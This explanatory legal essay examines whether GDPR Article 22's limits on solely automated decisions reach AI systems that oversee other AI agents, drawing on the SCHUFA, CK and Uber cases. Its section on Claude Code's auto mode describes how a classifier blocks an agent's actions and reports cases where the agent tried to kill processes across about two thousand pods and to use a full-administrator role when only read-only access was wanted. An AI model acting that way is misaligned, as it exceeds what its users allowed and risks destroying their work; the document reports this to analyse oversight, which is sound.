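# Legal limits on decisions made solely by automated systems, and whether they reach machines overseeing machines

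## What do the rules on solely automated decisions say, and what is machine-on-machine oversight?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main law on how organisations may use information about people. Its Article 22 restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that seriously affect someone. The preamble gives the examples of software that automatically refuses an online credit application and recruitment software that works without human intervention.

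Since the EU adopted the GDPR in 2016, companies have begun using machines to check other machines. One AI system writes code or moves files, while a second monitors it and can stop it automatically. Some of these stops have large consequences. Whether Article 22 of the GDPR applies to them depends first on what the article requires.

### The rule and its vocabulary

Article 22 uses several terms without defining them. Personal data are information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, such as a name, a medical record, or a customer number that a company can match to a customer. That person is the data subject. The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, and it is responsible for the result. A bank, for instance, is the controller of its customers' account records. Profiling is the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict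 something about a person, such as health, reliability or performance at work. Credit scoring is the standard example. Each EU country has at least one data protection authority, a public body that enforces these rules and handles complaints.

The GDPR's formal title is *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). Article 22(1) gives every data subject "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. That sentence contains four conditions, and the rule applies only when all of them hold:

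1. There is a decision. The GDPR does not define the word, and courts read it broadly.
2. The decision rests solely on automated processing. In other words there was no meaningful human involvement: no person with the authority and competence to change the outcome considered the relevant facts.
3. The decision is about a data subject, so about a human being and not a company or a computer.
4. It has a legal effect on that person, meaning a change in their legal rights or status (losing a benefit that the law grants, say), or a similarly significant effect, such as an automatic refusal of credit.

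Lawyers count these conditions differently. The Court of Justice of the European Union counted three in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the leading judgment on the article, because it treated the person as part of the wording on effects. Listing the person separately changes nothing in law, but it is useful when analysing machines that oversee machines, because their verdicts can easily have large consequences without there being an obvious person who is the subject of the verdict.

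Ireland's Data Protection Commission explains in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* that exceptions allow a controller to take such decisions with the person's express consent, where a contract makes them necessary, or where EU or national law authorises them. Safeguards typically include the person's right to have a human step in, to give their point of view and to contest the outcome.

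### From a French law of 1978 to the GDPR

The rule began in France, where parliament finished work on a law on computing, files and freedoms in December 1977. The law entered the statute book the following year. Article 2 of the final text, the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), barred courts from basing any decision that judged human behaviour on an automated profile of the person concerned. Public administrations and private organisations could use such a profile, but not as the only basis ("seul fondement") for their decision. Article 2 was blunter than later versions of the rule. It applied however serious the consequences were, and nobody had to object first. Article 3 added a right to know and contest the information and reasoning behind automated results that an organisation used against someone.

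Few countries copied the idea until the EU took it up in Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive, which required member states to pass laws giving every person the right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. Article 15 differed from the French law in two ways that still matter. It covered only decisions that produced legal effects or significantly affected the person, and it created a right instead of a ban. Like the French law, it focused on profiles, since the processing had to be "intended to evaluate certain personal aspects" of the person. In *Minding the machine*, the legal scholar Lee Bygrave (2000) called Article 15 one of the directive's most intriguing and innovative provisions, and also one of the hardest to interpret properly.

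For most of its more than twenty years in force, Article 15 was hardly ever applied. Researchers in the European network FIDIS looked for case law on it and found none. Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna (2022), in *Automated Decision-Making Under the GDPR*, a survey for the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, found a few cases. In 1998 France's highest criminal and civil court held that the article did not cover a computer comparison of a physiotherapist's treatments and fees with those of colleagues, because the comparison did not define anyone's profile or personality. In January 2018 Italy's data protection authority applied the Italian version of the rule to a car-sharing company that set personalised prices by algorithm, and fined it 60,000 euros. According to Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2019), in *The European Union general data protection regulation*, few companies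 complied with the directive as a whole, because its fines were so small.

The GDPR replaced the directive and has applied since 25 May 2018. As a regulation, it binds organisations directly in every member state, and it brought much larger fines. Article 22 keeps the core of Article 15 but adds explicit consent as an exception. Its main sentence no longer requires that the machine evaluate "personal aspects" and now refers to automated processing "including profiling". Most readers, including Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna, conclude that a decision can fall under Article 22 without any profiling. Bygrave argued the opposite in a chapter with Isak Mendoza but later changed his mind.

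Enforcement also increased. By April 2022, Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna could draw on more than 70 cases and official documents on automated decisions from 18 European countries and the United Kingdom, including 19 court rulings. Many rested on other parts of the GDPR, so Article 22 itself decided the outcome in only some of them.

### A prohibition, or a right that someone must invoke?

From 1995 until 2023, it was unsettled whether the words "shall have the right" prohibited solely automated decisions or gave each person a right they had to exercise. Under a prohibition, a controller must refrain from such decisions from the outset unless an exception covers them. If people must instead exercise a right, the controller may automate freely until somebody objects, and many people never will, some because they do not realise that a machine decided.

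Under the directive, a state could ban solely automated decisions or simply give people the opportunity to object to them, as Bygrave explained in 2000. Belgium banned them, while Sweden adopted an opt-out. The same automatic refusal could therefore be unlawful from the start in Belgium but lawful in Sweden until the applicant objected.

The GDPR's drafters meant to end such differences but kept the wording that had caused them. In 2018 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, took the stricter view that Article 22(1) is a general prohibition and applies "whether or not the data subject takes an action".

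In *Machine Learning, Cognitive Sovereignty and Data Protection Rights*, Bygrave disagreed with this interpretation, which he said treats the article as "a prohibition masquerading as a right". He admitted that a prohibition would make the rule more effective, but he thought that the wording, the legislative history and the rest of the GDPR all favoured a right that people can choose whether to exercise. He also noted that a sister law for the police and criminal justice, from the same year, expressly prohibits such decisions, so lawmakers evidently could have written an express ban into the GDPR if they had wanted one.

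The text also gives some support to the view that the rule applies whether or not anyone objects. Article 22(2) lifts the rule where the person has explicitly consented. If the rule applied only when someone objected, a controller would hardly need to ask for consent, because the person's silence would be enough. A defender of the objection-based reading can reply that consent rules out a later objection. That is coherent, but it fits poorly with the rest of the GDPR, which lets people withdraw their consent.

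A German lender refused a loan to a woman identified in court papers as OQ after the credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and demanded that it erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. In October 2018 OQ complained to Hesse's data protection authority, which rejected the complaint in 2020. She challenged the rejection before the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether calculating such a score is itself a decision under Article 22.

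On 7 December 2023 the Court of Justice answered that it is, where a lender draws strongly on the score. The Court also settled the older question in two sentences, holding that Article 22(1) "lays down a prohibition in principle" and that a person need not invoke it individually for a breach to exist. It gave little argument for this, relying on the opinion of Advocate General Pikamäe, the Court's adviser in the case, without working through the points that Bygrave had raised. But it relied on the prohibition later in the judgment, when it concluded that scoring of this kind is unlawful unless an exception applies. Its press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), repeats that the GDPR prohibits such scoring "in principle". The ruling also binds other national courts that face a similar issue.

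So EU law has returned, in this respect, to the position of French law in 1978. A controller needs an exception in place before its software starts making decisions, whether or not anyone complains. If Article 22 covers some of an automated overseer's interventions, those are therefore unlawful from the first one unless an exception applies.

### One machine checking another

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running commands on a computer or sending payments. Agents work quickly, sometimes for hours. A person who has to approve every step will either slow the agent down or stop reading closely. Many developers therefore place a second automated system between the agent and whatever the agent can change.

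Machine-on-machine oversight works roughly as follows. The agent, or overseen AI, proposes an action, such as deleting a folder. Before the action is carried out, the surrounding software sends the proposal to the overseeing AI, often with the user's instructions and the agent's recent steps. The overseeing AI checks the proposal against a set of rules or the user's request. It can then allow the action, allow it but flag it for a person to look at, block it so that the agent has to try something else, or pause the agent until a person steps in. In other set-ups, the overseeing AI checks logs after the event, when it can no longer prevent the action and can only raise an alarm or stop the agent from going further.

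Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, uses such a system in Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software for programmers. Claude Code used to ask its user for approval often. In "auto mode", which Anthropic describes in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a classifier (a model that sorts things into categories) checks each action instead. It targets actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After a block, Claude usually finds a safer route or asks the user. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in one session, the software goes back to asking a human for approval. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its subscription plans in August 2026, and in October it announced the same default for most Claude apps.

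In Claude Code's auto mode, the overseer is itself an AI model, and may be closely related to the agent it checks. When auto mode first appeared in March 2026, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that the checks seemed to run on Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of Anthropic's language models. According to the documentation he quoted, a separate model reviews the conversation and "decides whether the action matches what you asked for".

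Blocks are fairly common. At Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, about one session in ten since mid-May 2026 has included at least one. Anthropic also uses auto mode for its own staff's work and has described three actions the classifier prevented. In one long session, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs its programs, and prepared deletions that would have ended training jobs running on hundreds of processors. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran. In another case, an employee wanted read-only access to billing information, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control over the account. Anthropic picked these short accounts to recommend its product, so they are good evidence of what the classifier does but poor evidence of how often it is right.

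The cluster case resembles a solely automated decision in some ways. The classifier gave a verdict, which Anthropic's documentation calls a decision. By Anthropic's account, software rather than an engineer caught the commands, and a lot of expensive work depended on the result. But Article 22 protects a person who is subject to a decision, and the classifier judged a command from another program, Claude. Claude is not a data subject, and it cannot lose benefits or be refused a loan. Stopping a mass deletion also does not necessarily involve anyone's personal data. *Rethinking Decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR* (Davis and Schwemer, 2023) points out that the GDPR regulates automated decisions only so far as they involve processing personal data, which leaves some industrial tools outside it altogether.

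But people are usually involved. Someone gave Claude its instructions, and the classifier reads the conversation containing them. Someone's task stalls when the classifier blocks the commands, and other people would have lost their training runs if it had let them through. The drafters in 2016 had loan applicants and job seekers in mind, and had little reason to ask whether any of these people is "subject to" a decision that one machine made about another.

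## When does a machine count as having made the decision alone?

In many automated processes, a person takes the final step. For example, a bank employee refuses a loan after a credit agency's software calculates a score, or an engineer stops a job after a monitoring program raises an alarm. Companies used to assume that this person's involvement kept them outside Article 22, as Angela Maria Noguera explains in *Introductory Note to Case C-634/21, OQ v. Land Hessen (C.J.E.U.)* (2024). The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected that assumption in December 2023, when it ruled on the credit agency SCHUFA. Since then, determining whether a machine decided alone has required first identifying which step in the process was the decision, then examining what people contributed to it.

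### When a score is already a decision

SCHUFA sells German businesses estimates of how consumers will behave, such as how likely they are to repay a loan. Its software assigns a person to a group with comparable characteristics, assumes the person will behave as members of that group have, and produces a probability, called the score. SCHUFA lends no money itself. When OQ, the woman whose loan application had failed, challenged its data about her, SCHUFA replied that it only passed information to its customers, who made the decisions about contracts. According to Noguera, an employee of the bank made the final decision to turn her down.

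SCHUFA could therefore argue that neither step, taken separately, was a solely automated decision. The score was fully automated, but SCHUFA could present it as mere preparation for a decision, and although the refusal was clearly a decision, a human had made it.

The administrative court in Wiesbaden saw that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, borrowers would have no one to ask for an explanation. When Article 22 covers a decision, the GDPR entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". SCHUFA would not have to give that information, because it would not have made the decision, and the bank could not give it, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

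The CJEU agreed and worked through the conditions of Article 22 in order, starting with the word "decision", which the GDPR does not define. Article 22 covers acts that seriously affect someone as well as acts that change legal rights, and the GDPR's preamble adds that a decision "may include a measure". The judges concluded that the word was broad enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness. The Advocate General had gone further and inferred from the missing definition that the legislators wanted a broad meaning. A few months before the judgment, Davis and Schwemer pointed out that the Advocate General cited no authority for this inference, though they agreed with the conclusion.

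The judges dealt with the "solely" condition in one paragraph. Everyone accepted that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, and the Wiesbaden court's question described an automated calculation. Because they treated the score as the decision, the judges had no human contribution to weigh and did not consider the bank employee's role at this point.

The employee's behaviour mattered only for the last condition, the effect on the person. The Wiesbaden court had found that an insufficient score led the bank to refuse the loan in almost all cases, and the CJEU took this as proof that the score itself affected the applicant significantly. It then checked its reading against the purpose of Article 22. It warned that organisations could get around the article if a score were only a "preparatory act", because the safeguards would apply neither to the company that calculated the score nor to the one that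 refused the loan.

The agency that produces a score makes a decision under Article 22 when the lender "draws strongly" on it. The CJEU did not rule on whether the bank's refusal was also a solely automated decision. It said only that, even if it were, the bank would generally lack the information the applicant needed. The judges also did not say how heavily a lender must rely on a score to draw "strongly" on it. At one point they referred to a score that plays "a determining role", and the facts of the case were extreme.

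Suppose two lenders, Alder and Birch, buy scores from the same agency, and an employee at each lender signs every decision. Each lender receives 100 applications from people whose scores the agency rates as insufficient. Alder refuses 98 of them. Birch refuses 55 and lends to the other 45.

Alder resembles the bank in the SCHUFA case, and a score the agency sends there is very probably a decision. At Birch, a poor score hurts applicants, but nearly half of those who have one still get a loan, so income, savings or a long history with the lender must often outweigh it. The score would probably not play a determining role there. The agency therefore makes a decision when it sends a score to Alder but only provides information when it sends the same score to Birch. To tell the two cases apart, the agency has to know how its customers use the score, because its own calculations are the same in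 both.

The percentages are only evidence of reliance, though, because a lender can agree with a score without relying on it. People with poor scores often have poor files as well, so a careful employee at Alder who never looked at the scores might refuse most of the same 98. To distinguish agreement from reliance, a court could compare applicants who have similar files and different scores. If a better score turns a refusal into a loan when nothing else differs, the score determines the outcome. The CJEU did not examine this because it accepted the Wiesbaden court's findings of fact.

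Birch's figure can mislead too. Perhaps its employees refuse everyone below a very low score, 30 of the 100, without opening the file, then study the other 70 and refuse 25. That also makes 55 refusals, but the score determined 30 of them as fully as it did at Alder.

### Decisions that happen in stages

The researchers Reuben Binns and Michael Veale call the difficulty at Birch the problem of "locating decisions". As Davis and Schwemer summarise their work, a process can have several stages, and human involvement can vary by stage and by outcome. The same process may therefore involve a human for some people and not for others. Binns and Veale found no easy solution in the case law or in the regulators' guidance of the time.

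Suppose, for example, that 400 people apply for a job. Software ranks them, a recruiter reads the top 20 applications, and a manager interviews five people and hires one. If the decision is whom to hire, people made it. But nobody read the other 380 applications, so for those applicants the process ended when the software ranked them 21st or lower.

Davis and Schwemer argued that the text of Article 22 gives no reason to look only at the last step. A human's final decision can follow earlier decisions that a machine made alone. They also thought it absurd that an organisation could escape the rule by adding a human to the process whose involvement made no practical difference. Their example was a research tool they called LEGALESE, which finds similar past cases for a public official deciding whether someone gets a welfare benefit. They concluded that "decision" should include recommendations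 and other measures that lead to a particular result for an individual.

Six months later, the CJEU took a similar but narrower view, which requires strong reliance. Under the judgment, a tool like LEGALESE would make decisions if officials routinely copied the outcome of whichever past case it ranked highest, but not if they used it as they would use a library.

Bygrave makes a respectable argument on the other side. On his account, deciding about a person ordinarily means adopting an attitude, opinion or stance towards that person. He distinguished this from preparing, supporting or heading off a decision. But a credit score fits both descriptions, since it expresses an opinion about OQ and prepares the bank's refusal. The wording alone could not settle the SCHUFA case, which is probably why the judges relied so heavily on the gap in protection.

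Even on the broad reading, a decision differs from the processing that leads to it. Davis and Schwemer mention a bank that monitors payments for signs of money laundering. When the bank stops a payment, that can be a decision separate from the monitoring. Similarly, an overseeing AI may read thousands of lines of an agent's logs without deciding anything, but its verdict on them could count as a decision.

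If the overseeing AI only sends alarms to engineers, the engineers can be compared to the two lenders. They are like Birch if they investigate every alarm and often let the overseen AI carry on. If they stop it almost every time an alarm arrives, they are like Alder, and the alarm begins to look like the decision. Article 22 would still apply only if a person were subject to that decision.

### What a human reviewer has to do

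In many cases, one company collects the data, runs the software and employs the reviewer, and the dispute is about whether the reviewer's role counts as human involvement. If "solely" were read literally, an organisation could escape Article 22 by having someone click a button.

In February 2018 the Article 29 Working Party, the group of national authorities that preceded the European Data Protection Board, adopted guidelines known as WP251, which the Board endorsed that May. Under the guidelines, "solely" means that no human is involved in the decision process, but a controller cannot avoid the rule by fabricating human involvement. If someone routinely applies automatically generated profiles and has no actual influence on the result, the decision still counts as solely automated. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, a guide by Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD,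 reproduces this passage.

Under WP251, human oversight counts only if it is meaningful and not "just a token gesture". The same passage sets the standard of a reviewer with authority, competence and the relevant facts. WP251 also tells controllers to record the degree and stage of human involvement in the risk assessment that the GDPR requires for high-risk processing. In one example that falls outside the rule, software produces what is in effect a recommendation, and a person reviews it, takes other factors into account and makes the final decision.

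That example has to be read with more care since the SCHUFA judgment. The person's decision may well fall outside Article 22, but the recommendation could itself be a decision if the person draws strongly on it. Davis and Schwemer had already criticised WP251 as terse and misleading on this point because it assumed that the decision always comes last.

The AEPD breaks the test into four parts, one of which is that the reviewer must have the power to change the outcome. In its example, an algorithm predicts how likely a prisoner is to reoffend, a judge rules on parole, and a prison officer carries out the ruling. The officer can change neither the prediction nor the ruling, so the officer's involvement does not help meet the test.

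The reviewer must also understand the subject and the system well enough to disagree with the system's output. For an automated diagnosis, the reviewer must be a health professional from the relevant specialty.

A reviewer's independence is harder to establish. An organisation that has paid a lot for a system may discourage staff from questioning it, cap the number of results they can dispute, or make life unpleasant for those who do. The AEPD also warns of a bias towards authority, which leads reviewers to challenge the machine rarely or never, and experiments with human reviewers have measured something similar. The agency recommends continuous review of the process, in some cases with more than one person supervising.

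The last test is whether the reviewer has the means to do the job, and the AEPD is most concrete on this point. Someone who must check 100 reports of 100 pages every day would have to read about 21 pages a minute for eight hours. Even a well-trained, independent and fully empowered reviewer could not review them properly. Reviewers also need the information behind the result, including relevant facts that the system ignored, tools for reading it, and the ability to step in before the decision takes effect. The AEPD mentions boarding a flight or entering a gym as situations in which the effect may come too quickly for anyone to intervene.

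If a machine overseeing another machine must block a command within a second, a reviewer of the kind the AEPD describes has no time to act. In practice, either the block is solely automated or the command waits for a person.

None of these criteria specifies how often a reviewer should overrule the machine. The Dutch authority opened a consultation on the question in March 2025. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), its draft required reviewers to have real authority to overrule an algorithm and to use that authority when warranted. A reviewer who has never overruled the machine should raise suspicion, but a good system may simply make few mistakes. An organisation can usefully show how long its reviewers spend on a case, what they look at, and what happened when they disagreed with the machine.

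The United Kingdom kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 counts a decision as solely automated if no human played a "meaningful" part in it. Whoever assesses this must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. The test is close to the one in WP251 but has the force of law, whereas WP251 is a set of guidelines that do not bind EU courts. The Act does not define "meaningful" or specify which step in a process is the decision. British courts may take the SCHUFA judgment into account but need not follow it, because it came after the UK had left the EU. A British credit agency could therefore still argue that its scores only prepare the lender's decision.

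### Uber's automatic deactivations

On 21 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, announced a fine of 824,990,000 euros against the ride-hailing company Uber, the largest penalty so far for solely automated decisions. According to the regulator, Uber had no reviewer at the crucial moment.

Uber's software tracked how drivers drove and how customers rated them, and it temporarily suspended a driver's account when it detected possible fraud. According to Toby Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, a 2026 Reuters report based on the decision itself, this happened when, for example, the system flagged a driver for taking an unnecessary detour to inflate the fare or accepting a trip without intending to complete it. Low customer ratings also led to temporary deactivation and, if they persisted,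 to permanent deactivation. Drivers earned nothing through Uber while their accounts were off. The incidents in the case date from 2018 to 2022.

The case began in France when a human rights organisation, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, complained to the French data protection authority, the CNIL, on behalf of 171 drivers. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the complaint arrived in 2020 and was supplemented in 2021. The complaint also covered what Uber told drivers about their data and how it transferred that data outside the EU. Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands, so under the GDPR's system for cross-border cases the Dutch authority led the investigation and the French one cooperated. The same complaint had already led to fines of 10 million euros in 2023 and 290 million euros in 2024.

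The Dutch authority found what the CNIL summarises as a "complete absence of human intervention in the decision-making process", so it had little need to ask whether a reviewer was competent or had enough time. Software detected something, and the deactivation followed. In a law firm's note, *Dutch Data Protection Authority Fines Uber €825 Million for Fully Automated Deactivation*, Ravia and Hammer (2026) identify this as the decisive point. The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that a person should have looked at these decisions first. The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions.

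Uber disputes part of this. It told Sterling that it had never automated permanent deactivations, while the authority maintains that a computer sometimes carried them out for drivers with low ratings. The appeal may resolve this factual disagreement. The two accounts are closer on suspected fraud. Uber said that these suspensions were usually brief, that drivers could dispute them, and that it did not permanently deactivate the accounts without human review. It did not say that a person approved each suspension before it took effect.

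Human review after the suspension does not solve Uber's problem, because the authority treated the temporary suspension as a separate decision from any later one about whether to let the driver back. This is a simple case of the multi-stage problem, since a machine acted first and a person second. The right to human intervention is a safeguard for solely automated decisions that an exception already permits, and it does not turn them into human decisions. Amsterdam's court of appeal had already ruled in 2023 on drivers' claims against Uber and Ola, in judgments that matter most for what counts as a serious effect.

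Under the authority's approach, when a system stops something before a human reviews it, the stop can itself be a solely automated decision if it affects a person seriously enough. Some overseeing AIs work this way, pausing an agent until an engineer arrives.

The fine is based on Uber's revenue. The GDPR allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Uber's turnover in 2025 was about 44.5 billion euros, so the maximum was about 1.78 billion. The fine is about 1.85% of turnover, or 46% of the maximum. According to PPC Land, the published information does not divide the sum between the automated decisions and the failure to inform drivers, so outsiders cannot tell how much of it was for the breach of Article 22. The only larger GDPR fine is the 1.2 billion euros that Ireland imposed on Meta in 2023.

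Uber calls the amount disproportionate, partly because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That number covers a single year and leaves out suspensions for fraud, the other ground. But the authority has not published a total, so Uber's complaint is hard to judge.

Uber has appealed. According to the European Data Protection Board's October 2026 summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber has stopped the violations and no court has made a final decision yet. Courts often reduce or annul large GDPR fines. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis which found that courts had annulled, or companies were contesting, close to 40% of the 7.1 billion euros in fines that authorities had announced. For now, the Dutch DPA's decision is good evidence of how regulators read Article 22, but weaker evidence of what judges will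 accept.

### Does every scoring tool now make decisions?

After the SCHUFA judgment and the Uber decision, a company lawyer might conclude that almost every tool that scores people is now a decision-maker. Noguera expects SCHUFA to affect health care, insurance, housing and employment, where organisations also rely heavily on automated results. The reasoning seems to have no limit, because a machine produces every automated score by itself. If the score is the decision, the word "solely" excludes nothing. Davis and Schwemer recognised this as the obvious counterargument to their proposal, since courts are supposed to give every word in a law some effect.

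The Uber decision adds little to this worry. The authority found that Uber's software scored drivers and switched off their accounts with no human involved in between. A lawyer would already have called that a solely automated decision in 2018. Only the SCHUFA judgment moved the boundary, by extending it to cover a score that a human then used.

The judgment covers a score only if the user draws strongly on it and the effect on the person is serious. Many scoring tools fail one of these conditions, so the judgment does not change their legal position. A spam filter scores every email, but the consequences are usually trivial. Software that picks which advertisement a person sees will generally fall outside for the same reason, according to PPC Land. A hospital program that marks suspicious areas on a scan could have grave effects, but if a radiologist reads every scan in full and often disagrees,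 the program does not determine the diagnosis.

By contrast, recruitment software that ranks 400 applicants is probably making decisions if the recruiter reads only the top 20, and so is tenant-screening software if the landlord never replies to anyone who scores below a cut-off. The objection describes the law correctly in these cases, but it is hard to see the result as a mistake, because no human considered the people who lost out.

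The objection is strongest in a narrower set of cases. An employee at Alder might have real authority, read each file for twenty minutes, consider the applicant's payslips, and still give the score more weight than everything else combined. Under WP251, there is a good argument that the lender's decision had meaningful human involvement. Under the SCHUFA judgment, the agency's score is still a solely automated decision. The employee's review makes no difference for the agency, so "solely" has lost most of its force. The CJEU accepted this drawback because otherwise the applicant would have had nobody who could explain the score. Even if the judges chose correctly, they stretched the text.

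PPC Land lists three later cases that give some idea of how far authorities have taken the reasoning. In September 2025 the Austrian authority found automated credit-scoring indicators unlawful under Article 22. In November 2025 a German administrative court ordered SCHUFA to explain individual score calculations. In August 2026 a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks on potential customers before visiting their homes. The sample is small, but all three cases concern creditworthiness, and nothing in them suggests that authorities have begun to treat scoring tools in general as decision-makers.

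No CJEU ruling settles what happens when a single company calculates the score and employs the person who follows it. The court tied its warning about circumvention to a situation with three parties, in which one company calculated the score and another employed the person who used it. A company that does both could argue that there is no gap in protection, because it knows how its own software works and can explain it. The opposing argument, that a bank should not be able to avoid Article 22 by bringing its scoring in-house, seems stronger, since an applicant ruled out by a bank's own score needs protection just as much as OQ did. The question matters for machines that check other machines because the company that runs an overseeing AI will often also employ the engineers who read its alarms.

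## What makes an effect "legal" or "similarly significant"?

Article 22 does not cover most decisions that software makes about people without human involvement, because its last condition requires a legal or similarly significant effect. A music app picking the next song does not meet that condition, nor does an online shop choosing which shoes to show first. Either kind of effect is enough, but the GDPR defines neither, so lawyers rely on the WP251 guidelines and a fairly small set of rulings, several of which concern taxi drivers.

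### Decisions that change someone's rights

Under WP251, legal effects include changes to a person's rights under a contract. Its examples are cancelling a contract, granting or refusing a benefit provided by law (such as child benefit), and refusing someone citizenship or entry to a country. A decision that stopped someone from voting or suing would also count.

A decision in someone's favour can also have a legal effect. Software that grants housing benefit changes the applicant's rights just as much as software that refuses it, and the Working Party listed both outcomes as legal effects. This matters because an automated grant can be too small.

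It is less clear that refusing a loan has a legal effect, because the applicant had no right to a loan in the first place. In the SCHUFA case, the Advocate General argued that a refusal has both a legal effect and a similarly significant one. According to Biber (2024), in *Between Humans and Machines*, he reasoned that the applicant loses the benefit of a contract with the lender and also suffers financially. The argument for a legal effect seems weak, since by the same logic every shop that turned a customer away would change the customer's legal position. The CJEU did not need that argument, because a similarly significant effect was enough.

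Once a contract exists, even small decisions can change rights under it. Ola, a ride-hailing company, used software that fined drivers automatically. In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court ruled that these fines met the test because they affected the drivers' rights under their contracts. On the blog EU Law Analysis, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) noted that this was the first time a Dutch court had ordered a company to explain the logic behind a fully automated decision.

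The court's reasoning sets no minimum amount. Even a two-euro fine changes what the company owes the driver. The Working Party wrote that Article 22 covers only serious effects, which suggests that trivial changes to a contract should fall outside it. But the phrase "similarly significantly" seems to imply that legal effects are already significant. The CJEU has not settled the point, so a cautious controller will treat any automated change to contractual rights as covered.

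### Serious effects that leave rights unchanged

The 1995 directive covered decisions that "significantly" affected a person. The GDPR added the word "similarly", and the Working Party concluded that the effect must be about as serious as a legal one. The preamble (recital 71) gives two examples, the refusal of an online credit application and fully automated recruitment. In both, the person misses an important opportunity without losing any existing right.

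Under WP251, a decision must have the potential to do at least one of the following:

- significantly affect the person's circumstances, behaviour or choices;
- have a prolonged or permanent impact on the person;
- in the most extreme cases, exclude the person or discriminate against them.

A potential effect is enough, so a controller cannot wait to see whether anyone is harmed. The first factor is nearly circular, since it explains a significant effect as one that significantly affects something. The second, read alone, would cover trivial but permanent effects, such as a username that software assigns and nobody can change. The Working Party's more basic requirement is that the effect be great or important enough to deserve attention, and the three factors are best read as reasons for thinking that an effect meets it.

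The Working Party admitted that it was difficult to be precise and gave examples instead. They include decisions about someone's eligibility for credit, access to health services or admission to university, and decisions that deny someone a job or put them at a serious disadvantage at work. A person can also be affected because of other people's behavior. In one hypothetical, a credit card company cuts a customer's limit because of how others who live in the same area and use the same shops behave.

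By 2022, according to Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna, national courts and authorities were also considering whether the input data included inferences about a person's behaviour and whether the decision influenced the conduct of the people it targeted.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

An Austrian dispute concerned a mobile phone contract that would have cost 10 euros a month, much less than a typical loan. The operator refused to conclude or extend the contract with a woman identified in the court papers as CK. It relied on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which had found her not creditworthy enough. CK wanted to know how the agency had reached that result, and in February 2022 a Vienna court sent questions about the case to the CJEU.

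The CJEU decided *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien and Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025. The questions concerned what the agency had to explain and how far it could rely on trade secrets. The judges assumed that Article 22 covered the assessment and did not examine whether losing a contract of this size is a significant effect. The case is therefore weak authority for the view that it is.

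There are reasonable arguments for and against treating the refusal of a phone contract as a "similarly significant" effect. The contract was worth 120 euros a year, and someone without one can usually buy a prepaid card. But a phone contract is a modest form of credit, and recital 71 sets no minimum sum for the credit applications it mentions. People also need a working number to log in to a bank account or hear back from an employer.

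The assessment may also do more harm than the single refusal. In the SCHUFA case, the Advocate General thought that a negative score could restrict a person's freedom and stigmatise them. If several operators buy assessments from the same agency, CK may get the same answer from each of them, so the assessment would have a fairly large effect even though each refusal has a small one. This favours treating the assessment as significant, though a court would need evidence that other companies relied on it.

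### Ride allocation, pay, fraud scores and deactivation

On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in three cases that drivers had brought against Uber and Ola, seeking explanations of the companies' algorithms. According to *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), the court held that the GDPR gave the drivers a right to an explanation only for decisions that fall under Article 22, so they had to show that each system affected them seriously enough. The court assessed the systems one by one, granting most of the drivers' requests and refusing one driver's.

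Ride allocation was the least obvious candidate for a significant effect. Uber's software gathers nearby drivers and passengers into a batch and finds the best match among them, according to a note by the law firm De Clercq. In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted that this influenced how the contract worked in practice, but found no significant effect. The Court of Appeal disagreed, and a summary by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre lists assigning rides among the decisions that met the test.

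In its reasoning on pay, the court added up the effects of Uber's prices on each driver. Uber calculates a price for each trip in advance, and that price affects what the driver earns. The AI Incident Database quotes the court's view that the pricing system as a whole affects drivers considerably. Uber applies it to every passenger, so the prices are "successive decisions, each with financial consequences that determine the income they can earn".

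Suppose the software pays a driver 50 pence less per trip than it pays a colleague. The difference hardly matters on one trip, but for a driver who makes 60 trips a week, 46 weeks a year, it comes to £1,380 a year. Trip allocation works the same way. Missing one fare is a minor annoyance, but a driver who regularly receives fewer or shorter trips earns less all year.

The court's approach seems right for a system that keeps making the same kind of decision about the same person, even though Article 22 refers to "a decision" in the singular and no single price passes the threshold. An employer that set an annual salary by algorithm would clearly make a significant decision, and it would be strange if it could avoid the rule by dividing the same salary into 2,760 small payments. This does not mean that a company must add together unrelated decisions by different systems.

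The dispute about pay has continued in a 2026 collective action, in which the foundation WIE International alleges that Uber breaches the prohibition in Article 22, apparently by setting drivers' pay automatically.

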